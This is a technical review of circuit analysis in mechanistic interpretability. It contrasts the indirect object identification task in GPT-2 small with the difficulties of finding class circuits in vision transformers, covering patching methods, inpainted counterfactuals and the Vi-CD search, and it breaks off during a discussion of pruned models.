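# Circuit analysis in image classifiers when no task is given in advance

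## What does a predefined task do for circuit analysis?

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a neural network from its components. Researchers pick one behaviour of a trained network, look for the small part of its computation that produces the behaviour, and try to explain what each piece of that part does. Much of the recent work concerns language models, where the behaviour is usually a task that researchers defined before they looked inside the model. An image classifier comes with class labels instead, and a label gives the right answer without indicating which computation to look for. How much this matters depends on what a task contributes to the analysis, which is easiest to see in a language task that researchers have studied for years.

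### Image classifiers, circuits and features

An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The most common dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. Classifiers come in two main designs. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, so each layer works on local neighbourhoods and keeps the two-dimensional layout. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which has very little of this structure built in. It cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the sequence of vectors much as a language model processes a sequence of words. For example, a 224 by 224 pixel picture cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 196 vectors. The model adds information about position,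 puts one extra vector (the class token) in front, and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of parallel units called attention heads, which move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Finally, a small classification head computes the logits from the class token.

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared channel that every head and every MLP reads from and adds its output to. Because the outputs are added together, any component's output can reach any later component. This is also true of language models. The base-size ViT and GPT-2 small, the language model in most of what follows, both have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the tools for analyzing one carry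 over fairly directly to the other.

Those tools treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small at this level of detail. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

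Nodes can also be smaller than a head, such as single neurons or features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations (the numbers inside it while it runs) that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve or a patch of fur. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers have not settled whether such features make better units than neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods on language models, found SAE features no better than plain neurons for locating the variables that a task depends on.

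### Indirect object identification

In circuit analysis, a task consists of a set of inputs, their expected outputs and a metric for success. Most methods also require each clean input to be paired with a corrupted one that has the same structure but a different expected output.

The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, while John is the subject and is named twice. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to A", and used each template a second time with the first two names swapped. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short list of common words.

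Their main measure of success was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, presumably because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, so even the claim that GPT-2 small "can do" IOI should come with a number. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue for the logit difference because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. Some part of the model must register that a name should come next, and that part is of no interest here. The measure also suits the residual stream, where contributions add up, so one can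 credit each component with its share.

Wang and colleagues made their corrupted sentences by putting three unrelated names into the same templates, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so no single answer is right. Hanna and colleagues replaced only the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

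The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. (A head "attends" to a position when it draws information from there. The counts include three heads that show their group's pattern only weakly.)

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", copy information about "John" |
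| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, through the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
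| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are out of action |

From top to bottom, the table roughly follows the order of the computation. In effect, the model finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues checked each role separately. For example, to test whether name movers copy names, they computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The account covers only attention heads. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them at once made the model unable to do the task, and the MLPs' role remained unexplained.

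### Activation patching

The main tool for finding such a circuit is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. The version used to find necessary components works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence, but overwrite the output of one component with the stored value.
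3. Let the later layers compute as usual and read off the logit difference.
4. Compare it with the value from the untouched clean run. If, say, it falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the component carries something on which the answer depends.
5. Repeat for every component, and average over many pairs of sentences.

One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and see which component restores the right answer. The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where the model needs two components together, so breaking either one does damage, but restoring only one doesn't bring back the right answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one works, but breaking one has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

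Patching in activations from a well-chosen partner sentence removes only the information that differs between the two sentences. Setting a component's output to zero is simpler, and some studies do it, but this removes everything the component does, including work unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and instead used average activations over the three-name sentences.

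The choice of corrupted, or counterfactual, input determines what a patching experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the options for indirect object identification (IOI). If the corrupted sentence has other names in the same pattern, patching shows where the model represents the names. Swapping the names' positions while keeping the same giver and receiver leaves the right answer unchanged and shows where the model stores position. Using a third name in the last clause shows which parts of the model respond to repetition. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the alternative is a random name, for example, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. This sensitivity is also a practical problem, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways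 of corrupting the input can lead to different interpretations.

Plain patching also changes everything downstream of the component. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which confines the change to chosen routes between two points. They started at the output and found the heads that affect it directly (the name movers and their negative counterparts), then the heads that affect the name movers, and so on backwards. They also used pairs of sentences to show that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. When they patched in outputs with both signals inverted, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher than the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had been lower before.

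### Estimates from gradients

Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component or edge, and with tens of thousands of edges this becomes slow. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, the slope of the metric with respect to each activation, which a network's ordinary training machinery computes for all activations at once. Writing z for the clean activation, z′ for the corrupted one and m for the metric, the estimated effect of the patch is

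change in m ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z.

If an activation would move from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated change is 0.3. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this estimate to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It takes two forward runs and one backward run per pair of sentences, regardless of the number of edges. They averaged the size of each edge's score over many pairs, sorted the edges and kept the top k as the circuit.

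The estimate is crude. Syed and colleagues compared it with true patching edge by edge on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak fit (R² = 0.27). Yet on average over three tasks, EAP was better at recovering the circuits that humans had found by hand than an older automated method that performs the real patches. Syed and colleagues point out that this is an imperfect test, because the circuits found by hand are imperfect too.

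A straight-line approximation fails worst where the curve is flat at the starting point, because the edge gets a score near zero even if the metric would change sharply further along the way to the corrupted value. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It takes the slope at several points on the straight line between the corrupted input and the clean one (they settled on five), averages the slopes, and multiplies the average by the same difference z′ − z. This needs a few more runs but still takes far less compute than patching every edge.

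EAP-IG remains in regular use. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared it with a newer variant, EAP-GP, on IOI and kept EAP-IG because EAP-GP's circuits did much worse. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the underlying approximation.

### Faithfulness and completeness

An attribution score ranks edges. It does not establish that the top few hundred, taken together, can do the job. For that researchers measure faithfulness: they leave only the circuit working, replace everything outside it with activations from the corrupted input (or with averages), and see how much of the performance remains. In the form that Mueller and colleagues use,

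f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where G is the full model, C the circuit, ∅ the model with every component replaced, and m the metric, here the logit difference. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.2. Then f = (3.2 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9, and the circuit recovers nine tenths of what the whole model adds over the empty one. Subtracting the empty circuit's score matters, because a circuit should get no credit for what is left when nothing works.

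The value f can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may beat the full model at IOI, which would make it a worse description of the model despite its better performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two separate measures, one that rewards performance and one that penalises any distance from f = 1. Wang and colleagues used a simpler calculation without the empty circuit. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

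Faithfulness scores also show where gradient approximations to activation patching find worse circuits. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from true activation patching soon passed 0.8 as edges were added, whereas those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the logit difference was the metric. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG did far better. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout, but the IOI results show that it can't fully replace activation patching.

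A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. A complete circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, so circuit and model still behave alike when researchers knock out the same components in both. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the IOI task, for example, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying. Yet a smaller circuit without the backup heads had looked about as faithful as the full one. Even the full 26-head circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test. A search for the most damaging knockouts found sets of heads for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

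A well-defined task also does not guarantee that its circuit is specific to that task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. When they used EAP-IG with whole heads and MLPs as nodes, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. With single neurons as nodes, the circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly from one example to the next. These results make it harder to infer a mechanism from a list of important components. Testing whether the circuits were task-specific required several separate tasks to compare.

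### What the IOI task supplied

Wang and colleagues needed considerable skill and patience to find their circuit, but the predefined task gave them four things they would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

1. A template that holds everything else fixed. From one sentence to the next the grammar and the situation stay the same, and only the names, places and objects change. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives this controlled variation as a reason for choosing IOI, along with the one-word answer that makes scoring easy. (A fixed template does not ensure a single mechanism, even for IOI.)

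2. A matched counterfactual. For every sentence there is a partner that lacks the repeated name and keeps the rest. Patching between the two isolates the information that the task depends on, and the same pairs serve to test the finished circuit for faithfulness.

3. Aligned positions across examples. Wang and colleagues used only words that the model reads as a single unit, so that within a template the second mention of the subject always falls at the same place. They could then average a head's activation "at the second John" over many sentences. Across templates the grammatical role of a position changes, and for that reason they took the averages one template at a time.

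4. A guess at the algorithm against which to read the circuit. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because a person can state a procedure that solves it, and they matched groups of heads to the steps of that procedure. The match also yields predictions. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

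## What is missing when the model classifies images?

To find a circuit in an image classifier, researchers usually start from a set of photographs that share a label such as "zebra". The label fixes the expected output, so they can measure success by accuracy or the class logit. But they lack the template, matched counterfactual, aligned positions and guess at an algorithm that made the IOI task convenient.

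*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of features and circuits in three vision transformers, notes in its appendix that vision models often lack clearly defined tasks, whereas language models have tasks such as indirect object identification (IOI). Sonia Joseph, who helped develop a software library for this kind of research, raises a related problem in *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (2024). She argues that a dataset's labels determine the terms researchers can use to describe a model. For example, it is hard to find out how a video model represents intuitive physics if nobody has captioned the videos with terms such as "object permanence". She adds that the field has no gold standard for interpretability and that many claims about which layers are interpretable are folklore. Her complaint is more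 about missing ground truth than missing tasks, though researchers who lack one will often lack the other.

### Photographs without a template

IOI sentences share the same grammar and situation, while photographs of zebras can differ in pose, background, scale, light and visible parts all at once. One photograph may show a single head behind a fence, and another may show a distant herd. If a component is active on the first and inactive on the second, the comparison does not show which of these differences matters.

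The label also covers only part of the picture. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, with Neel Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a man eating a burrito, which ImageNet labels "burrito" although it also shows the man, his shirt and the cutlery. Joseph also fed the final vector of every patch, one at a time, into a ViT's classification head, which normally receives only the class token. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the head classified the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although training had rewarded only one class per picture. So the model computes information about several classes in the same image, and the label names only one of them.

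Photographs of the same class might still trigger the same computation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* selects the 100 most important features in each layer for each image, then measures how much these sets overlap between images, minus the overlap expected by chance. The overlap grows in the later layers for images of the same class and stays low for images of different classes. So photographs of the same class apparently share fewer features early in the computation than near the model's answer. With an IOI template, the early steps are comparable too, since nearly all the words are the same.

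### Choosing the corrupted image

Researchers can corrupt an IOI sentence by changing one word, but in a photograph the evidence for "zebra" is spread over many patches. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding class circuits in vision transformers, points out that researchers therefore cannot confine the corruption to a single unit. They have tried several substitutes for the one-word change. The choice of counterfactual determines what patching can find, so each substitute leads to a circuit that answers a different question.

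The crudest option is noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with models that take a picture together with a question and answer in words. The researchers added random noise to the vectors of all image patches, enough to bring accuracy down to chance. They then restored one component at a time to its clean value and computed

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(corrupted),

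where Δ is the logit difference between the correct and the incorrect answer. If Δ is 4 on the clean image, 0 under noise and 1 after the restoration, the component's indirect effect is 1, a quarter of the total. Noise removes the object, its surroundings, the colours and the lighting together. The scores therefore show which components carry visual information to the answer, whatever that information is about. On photographs of zebras, a component that merely registers a grassy scene could score well.

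One can also do without a second image and replace an activation with a typical value. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the median of each feature over the dataset. The importance of the connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is approximately

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′),

where u′ is the median of u, and m is the logit of the class minus the average logit of all classes. This is attribution patching with a fixed reference value in place of a corrupted input. If a feature is silent on most images, its median is zero and the replacement amounts to switching it off. The resulting circuit shows what is unusual about this image and favours the class, whether or not it belongs to the object. The researchers tried this on seven ImageNet classes in which models are known to rely on misleading cues. They took one image per class that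 contained the cue, and the circuits consistently included a feature for it. The koala circuit had a feature for eucalyptus, the hummingbird circuit one for bird feeders, and the racket circuit one for tennis courts and players.

Matched pairs of images that differ in one property come closest to the IOI method, and some visual questions allow them. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses questions whose answer is "left" or "right". The researchers flipped each picture horizontally, which reverses the answer, and kept only the pairs for which the model got both versions right. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a ViT fine-tuned to count objects, and removing one of two objects changes the model's answer from 2 to 1. Żukowska and colleagues also studied attacks in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. The same picture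 without the word is an almost perfect match for the altered one.

Mirroring a photograph of a zebra doesn't change its class, so the mirrored copy can't serve as a contrasting example. Comparing the zebra with a horse in the same pose against the same background would reveal the circuit that distinguishes the two animals, but such pairs of photographs are rare. Joseph did switch a ViT's prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by patching the output of one attention head in layer 11 at the class token. She left open whether that head plays the same role for other images that contain both cats and dogs, and what the rest of the circuit looks like.

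Żukowska and colleagues study whole classes by removing the object altogether. They use ForAug, a dataset of ImageNet photographs edited in two steps.

1. Segmentation marks the region of the picture that belongs to the object.
2. An inpainting model fills the marked region, so that the result looks like a photograph of the same place without the object.

For each class, they take 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly and pair each with its inpainted version. To test a candidate circuit, they run the model on a mixture of the two. Component v receives component u's output on the original photograph if the edge from u to v is in the circuit, and u's output on the inpainted version otherwise.

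An inpainted image looks much more like an ordinary photograph than noise does, so a drop in performance is more likely to come from the loss of the object. Żukowska and colleagues keep the background on purpose. Components that respond only to the background behave much the same in both runs, so patching them changes little and the search tends to drop them. The resulting circuit shows what responds to the object's presence.

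As a result, the circuit can't show how much the model relies on the background. In the koala example, most of the eucalyptus would remain after inpainting, so the circuit would leave it out. Graffiti on a freight car, another of the seven cues, would be removed along with the car, so the circuit could still include it. Background information also still reaches the output through the edges outside the circuit, and it may help the circuit produce the right answer.

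Another limitation is that inpainting removes the whole object, so the stripes, outline, fur and any sign of an animal disappear together. This is like deleting both names from an IOI sentence, which would make any component that detects a name seem to belong to the circuit. To isolate the stripes, the edit would have to change them and leave the rest of the animal in place. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that other inpainting methods could produce image pairs that differ in only one concept.

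| Corrupted input | What differs from the clean image | Question that the circuit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on all patches | All visual content | What carries visual information to the answer? |
| Median or mean activations | Whatever is unusual about this image | What in this image favours the class, on the object or off it? |
| Matched image | One chosen property | What separates one answer from the other? |
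| Inpainted image | The whole object | What responds to the object being there? |

### Patches do not line up

Researchers who study language models take care to keep positions aligned across examples, as they are within an IOI template. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), for instance, modifies a benchmark task about the colours of objects so that every example has the same number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads).

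A zebra's ear may fall on the 40th patch in one photograph, on the 112th in another, and outside the frame in a third. If researchers averaged the activations at the 40th patch over many photographs, they would mix activations from ears with activations from sky. Even a small shift in position can matter. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a feature in the earliest layer that responds to an L-shaped corner when it fits the patch grid, but not when the same corner is split across several patches.

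Images also have many more positions. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, while a ViT with 196 patches and a class token has 197 positions, or about 38,800 ordered pairs that information could move between. The same researchers judged that circuits with this much detail would be too large for people to read, so they averaged each feature over all positions and left the attention heads out of the graph. Using totals over positions also made the calculation about 200 times faster.

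A circuit without positions doesn't show which information moves between which positions, which is largely what the roles in the IOI circuit describe. For example, a name mover attends from the last word to the indirect object and copies it. Without positions, we could only say that it copies names, and the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from one of the two names, would be hard to describe.

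Inpainting restores alignment within a pair, because the original and the inpainted photograph have the same layout, but it does not align one zebra photograph with another. The class token has the same role in every image, so it is a natural place for activation patching. However, patching the class token alone does not show how the image patches produced the information it collects.

Joseph also mentions that in a language model like GPT-2, a word can draw only on the words before it, whereas in a ViT every patch can attend to every other patch, so the direction of information flow can be unclear. If induction heads exist in image models, they would have to look different there, because in language they depend on one word following another.

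### No procedure to compare the circuit with

A person can explain how to find the indirect object in an IOI sentence, but nobody can write down a comparable procedure for recognising a zebra. A list of likely features, such as black and white stripes and the outline of a horse, doesn't specify how many stripes are enough, what happens when the legs are out of view, or in what order the model combines the evidence.

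Lists of this kind still have some use. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers expected a ViT to recognise a Granny Smith apple by its green colour and round shape, and the circuit for one image matched this expectation. It had features for green in the early layers, for round shapes from layer 6, for round fruit by layer 8 and for Granny Smiths from layer 9. But many different circuits would also have matched. A teapot circuit from the same study begins with features for a greyish tone and shiny highlights, which would be hard to predict from the word "teapot". The IOI procedure made a much more specific prediction, about which extra name would confuse the model.

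Even naming the parts is harder in an image classifier than in a language model. Joseph points out that a language model has a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas a ViT has no dictionary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 ImageNet classes serve as a makeshift dictionary, but they leave out many visual concepts.

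### Ready-made concepts

A commenter on Joseph's post saw this shortage as a reason to study images. Researchers can look for the circuit for indirect object identification because grammar already has the concept of an indirect object. But a language model may also use patterns that help predict text and that people have no term for. Nobody would think to look for the circuit behind such a pattern, and researchers who found a feature for it might dismiss it as uninterpretable. On this view, language only seems transparent, and that impression may have held back research on language models. People have few prior ideas about how to divide up what they see in images, so researchers would have to learn to handle unfamiliar concepts, and could then apply those methods to language.

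The commenter called this a hunch and was thinking mainly of models that generate or compress images. Classifiers are a partial exception because people chose the classes, so one expects features related to them, such as the floppy-ear detectors that earlier circuit research described. Joseph agreed with the comment and suggested that vision may be the more general case, since human culture has already shaped language into units that people understand. Another commenter was less convinced, arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain and that there was little reason to think methods that could solve the problems of language models would fail on images.

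The feature ratings in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* give some support to the commenter's suspicion of language, even for classifiers. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated how interpretable individual features were, without knowing which were SAE features and which were plain neurons. Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Middle-layer features included the narrow space between two objects and geometric constructs such as vanishing points, and took considerable effort to interpret. People have fewer ready words for these than for the colours and lines in early layers or the objects in late ones. The researchers note that studies of language models have found something similar, which would make vision less of a special case.

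### Classification is already a task

One can object that nothing is missing, because classification has inputs, expected outputs and a metric, as the definition of a task requires. Żukowska and colleagues define a class circuit in these terms, as a set of diverse images that the model correctly assigns to a class, a performance measure such as accuracy, and a faithful set of edges. The inpainted photographs also give them a corrupted counterpart for every input.

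Photographs that share a class label meet the formal definition of a task, but the definition does not guarantee that a single mechanism classifies them all. One could define a language task in the same way by collecting all texts in which the next word is "Mary". The inputs, outputs and metric would be well defined, but the collection would include IOI sentences, stories with only one character and prayers that begin with "Hail". Few people would expect a single mechanism behind all of them. A class label also groups photographs by the answer. Zebra photographs may well have more in common than texts that continue with "Mary", but the label does not establish that they do.

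A better objection is that language tasks are not natural units either. A task like IOI is a human concept that researchers turn into a dataset, and the circuit they find depends on that dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows this with pairs of tasks from earlier circuit research, including IOI and addition. A circuit found on one task alone was not faithful to both, but a search on an equal mixture of the two found a circuit with 5% of the model's edges that was. Neither the search procedure nor a good faithfulness score shows whether the data contain one task or two.

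*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) mentions a study in which circuit discovery methods generalised poorly to adversarial examples, which suggests that they are sensitive to the data used to find and test a circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reports that the circuits for the IOI and coloured-objects tasks share most of their components. These tasks look quite different to a person, so the boundaries people draw between tasks may not exist inside the model.

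These results reduce the difference between language and vision but don't eliminate it. Researchers who generate their own sentences know what they varied, and if they suspect that a dataset mixes two mechanisms, they can write more sentences to check. Researchers who use existing photographs of zebras didn't choose how the images vary, and the labels may not record the differences that affect the model's computation.

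An image can be part of a well-defined task if a question comes with it. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) gives vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. For counting, the model gets either a list of words or a picture of the objects, followed by a question such as "How many bananas are there?" The question defines the task, so a different question about the same picture would define a different task. A plain classifier has no input for a question, and its training fixed the only one it answers, which is what class the image belongs to. Researchers who want a narrower task have to define it through their choice of images, so Joseph asks for datasets of very simple visual reasoning problems, such as adding two apples to two apples.

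### Did the known circuits require the algorithm in advance?

A stronger version of the commenter's complaint about familiar concepts is that researchers may have found the known language circuits only because they could specify the algorithm beforehand. If so, the successes in language are weak evidence that circuit analysis will work for behaviours no one can describe step by step, such as recognising a zebra.

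IOI gives this criticism some support, since Wang and colleagues had a procedure from the start that helped them read the circuit. But they also found backup heads and heads that lower the score of the right name, which a person writing down how to find the indirect object would have no reason to include.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what a circuit computes, while ACDC searches for circuits automatically by patching edges one by one. In a comment on causal scrubbing, Joseph asked how the two methods relate. Causal scrubbing seems to need a fairly specific hypothesis, whereas ACDC seems to need only a dataset, a metric and a behaviour. She wondered whether ACDC could be run first to help develop a hypothesis, which causal scrubbing would then test.

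For image classifiers, the first of these steps works without a known algorithm. Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to vision transformers without having to say how the model recognises a class. But the search returns a list of connections between heads and MLPs, which is not yet a hypothesis. In IOI, the known procedure helped researchers turn such a list into a hypothesis. For the class "zebra", they would have to work out the steps from the circuit itself, using photographs that differ in many ways at once.

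## What do circuits for a whole class achieve?

A class label is a reasonable task for circuit analysis, even though it does not describe an algorithm. An image classifier learned to produce these labels, so researchers don't have to impose a task from outside, as they do when they choose IOI for a language model. ImageNet also has many photographs of every class, so researchers can run the same search on many classes and compare the circuits without writing templates. Variety within a class can help too, because a component that matters for only one photograph should drop out when the search averages over a hundred. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, considers one class against all the rest a natural and tractable task for image classifiers, and uses class circuits to test whether removing weights makes a model simpler.

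### How Vi-CD finds a class circuit

Żukowska and colleagues define a class circuit as a dataset, a metric and a faithful set of edges. Their method, Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), finds the edges. They tested it on two base-size vision transformers: ViT-B, which was trained on ImageNet labels, and OpenCLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. OpenCLIP has no built-in classes, so its logit for a class is the dot product of a vector computed from the image and a vector computed from the class name.

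The nodes are again attention heads and MLPs. In the usual graph for GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Each input has its own edge from every earlier component. In a ViT of the same size, the last layer's heads can receive input from 144 sources: the 143 heads and MLPs of the earlier layers and the initial patch vectors. With 12 heads and three inputs per head, the last layer's heads have 144 × 12 × 3 = 5,184 incoming edges.

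Żukowska and colleagues add a shared input node for a layer's heads, so that one edge connects an earlier component to all of them. This leaves 144 edges instead of 5,184. With one such node per layer, the whole model has roughly 2,000 edges instead of 32,491, few enough to patch one by one. However, an edge in this graph shows only that information reaches a layer's heads, not which head uses it.

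The search then works as follows.

1. Take the class's 128 photographs and their inpainted versions.
2. Start with the full graph. Pick an edge, replace what it carries with the value from the inpainted photographs, and measure how much the logit of the class changes.
3. If the logit depends on the edge by more than a chosen threshold, keep the edge. Otherwise leave the replacement in place.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier replacements still in force.
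5. At the end, run the model with only the remaining edges working and measure its accuracy on the class.

Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each class and model. They looked for the smallest circuits that kept more than 80% of the performance.

Testing edges in sequence matters when two edges carry the same evidence and either one is enough. EAP scores every edge in the intact model, so both get low scores and the circuit may include neither. In a sequential search, removing one makes the other necessary, so one of them survives. Which one survives can depend on the search order.

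### Accuracy with few edges

On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and it made little difference whether it averaged the slope over 3, 5 or 10 points. EAP did barely better than removing edges at random. Results were similar on OpenCLIP, where the gradient-based circuits had low accuracy until they contained a much larger share of the edges. Vi-CD's disadvantage is that it takes more computation, since it has to patch every edge at least once.

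So a small part of the graph is enough for the model to recognise a class, and gradient estimates are bad at finding it. Someone who had tried only EAP might have concluded that image classifiers have no compact class circuits. But 10% of 2,000 edges is still 200, which is a lot for a person to make sense of.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure. If the zebra logit leads the runner-up by 8 in the full model but only by 1 in the circuit, both still predict "zebra" and accuracy is unchanged. The faithfulness formula used for language models would reflect this loss. The test also uses only photographs of the class itself, so a circuit that raised the zebra logit for any large animal could pass.

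### Similar classes and joined circuits

To compare the circuits of two classes, Żukowska and colleagues divided the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard similarity of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. For example, two circuits of 200 edges with 120 in common have a similarity of 120 / 280 = 0.43. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for the two corgi breeds, Pembroke and Cardigan, shared far more edges with each other than with the circuits for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. When the researchers repeated the search and kept only the edges that appeared every time, dog breeds still overlapped much more with each other than with unrelated classes.

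We would expect this if the circuits reflected how the model recognises things, and it would have been worrying if a corgi's circuit had resembled a revolver's. It's weaker evidence about mechanisms, because an edge is only a connection, and the same edge could carry information about ear shape for one breed and leg length for another.

They also tested whether circuits can be combined, using Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, such as tench, church and parachute. For each pair of classes, they merged a circuit for one with a circuit for the other in eight different combinations, and ran the merged circuits on images of both classes. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training. This goes beyond the accuracy test for single circuits, because the images now come from two classes that the circuit could confuse. But similar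 classes, such as two corgi breeds, would have been a harder test.

Finally, Żukowska and colleagues searched for circuits directly on mixed sets of images, half from each of two classes. Most of the edges in these pair circuits were also in the circuits for both single classes. They conclude that the model tells two classes apart with the same pathways it uses to recognise each one. But if an edge belongs to the circuits of both tench and church, its presence can't explain why the model chooses one over the other. That would have to depend on what the edge carries, which the circuit doesn't show. The criterion for overlap was also loose, since an edge counted as part of a class's circuit if it had appeared in any of the repeated searches for that class.

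### Circuit size as a measure of simplicity

If circuits explain how a model recognises a class, smaller circuits should mean a simpler model. Earlier research on language models found smaller circuits in models with few nonzero weights, and Zhang tested whether the same is true of image classifiers.

Zhang mainly studied DeiT-III, a base-size ViT trained on ImageNet, and repeated some of the experiments on a related model, DeiT-B. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with a method that drops weights that are small or multiply small activations. A short retraining then recovered some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 83.7% before pruning, 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed and 61.5% with 90% removed. Because retraining alone can change a model, Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy as a control.

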